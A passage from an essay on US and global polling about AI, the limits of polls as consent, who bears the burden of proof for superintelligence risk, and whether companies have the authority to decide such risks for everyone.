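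The overall result changes little from poll to poll. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share at 63%, with 19% choosing "about the right pace". Pew also recorded 16% as not sure, which may explain why fewer people chose the middle answer. Results by party vary more. In a poll around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 12 points more than in the AP-NORC poll.

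Wording affects how many people seem positive about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that used random samples. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and also offered a middle answer. Of these adults, 52% were more concerned, 37% chose the middle answer, and 9% were more excited. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good.

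In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. These answers don't show how likely people think extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned. The same poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

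Polls about stopping AI can look contradictory even when their answers are compatible. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. One person could give both answers by preferring slower development to a halt, but the bill to no change. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, a narrower question that leaves less room for this ambiguity.

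### What polls cannot settle

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and people elsewhere often view AI more favorably. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. But another 37-country survey, described for Pew in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Liking today's AI also doesn't imply agreeing to superintelligence, which a person may never have considered.

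Consent requires understanding a specific proposal and being able to refuse it. A patient consents to an operation after hearing what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. An opinion poll doesn't meet this standard, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not weighed a particular system with a known risk. Short poll answers also hide mixed feelings. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, one participant in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried.

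Even a well-informed majority can't consent for everyone. If 70% of people accepted a 5% chance of extinction, the other 30% would face the same chance of dying. Democracies often impose smaller risks on minorities, such as by allowing cars, but they can change those decisions later. Polls also can't establish whether a system is safe, which takes scientific evidence.

Governments could learn more from a *citizens' assembly*, in which randomly chosen people spend weeks hearing evidence and debating it before they vote. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Members of an assembly on superintelligence would face the same difficulty as the scientists, because they would hear from experts who disagree about the basic facts. The assembly could still show how much risk people would accept for a given benefit once they had thought about it.

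### Who has to prove what

On the precautionary view, whoever creates a risk for everyone has to justify it. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows whether human-level AI is possible or whether people could control it, and that this uncertainty doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. Drug laws already require manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

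One objection is that no general technology could have passed a test of need in advance. When the first laser worked in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now carry internet traffic and correct eyesight. This is a good argument against making developers list every benefit beforehand. It doesn't excuse them from showing that a system is safe, because people fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody feared that of lasers. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the usual case for superintelligence, which relies on specific predictions such as cures for cancer and ageing.

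Another reply is that no choice about superintelligence has everyone's consent, and that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else.

This weakens the idea that waiting needs no justification, but the comparison with surgery overlooks that a patient chooses for one person, while a launch would affect many people whose interests differ. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life and a failure would kill everyone. Someone with ten years left would gain, on average, from a launch at any risk below 67%. Someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25%. A launch at 40% risk would therefore benefit old people, on average, at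 the expense of the young.

Both sides could reasonably be asked for evidence. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. People who want another year should explain what research would lower the risk that much, and developers who want to go ahead should explain why a year of research wouldn't. This favours a delay with regular reviews over a permanent ban, as long as safety research is making progress. Counting future generations would justify waiting for much smaller reductions in risk.

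### Whether a company may decide

A developer with good evidence of safety might still lack the right to decide for everyone. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that people should have a say in any government whose decisions affect them. If it also applies to companies, a board of directors has no authority to take a risk on behalf of eight billion people. By the same principle, the US Congress lacks that authority too, because only Americans elect it.

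Philosophers who favour free markets also accept limits on imposing risk. Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that compensation could not justify every risky act, partly because people would live in fear of such acts. Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction.

Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never abuses it. A company with a perfectly obedient superintelligence might have such power over whole countries. Safety research can't solve this problem. To solve it, the company would have to accept outside control over how it used the system.

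Companies can reply that they already obey laws made by elected governments, but the lack of a law against superintelligence is weak evidence of public approval, since legislatures often take years to respond to a new technology. Companies can also point out that carmakers and phone companies transformed society without a vote. However, customers could refuse to buy those products, and governments could regulate cars after seeing the damage, while a bystander can't opt out of a disaster that kills everyone.

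Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators came second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies fourth. Scientists can estimate a risk, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. That is a political decision, and Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make it, but no institution currently makes that possible. A treaty would come closest, though it would give little say to people whose governments don't answer to them.
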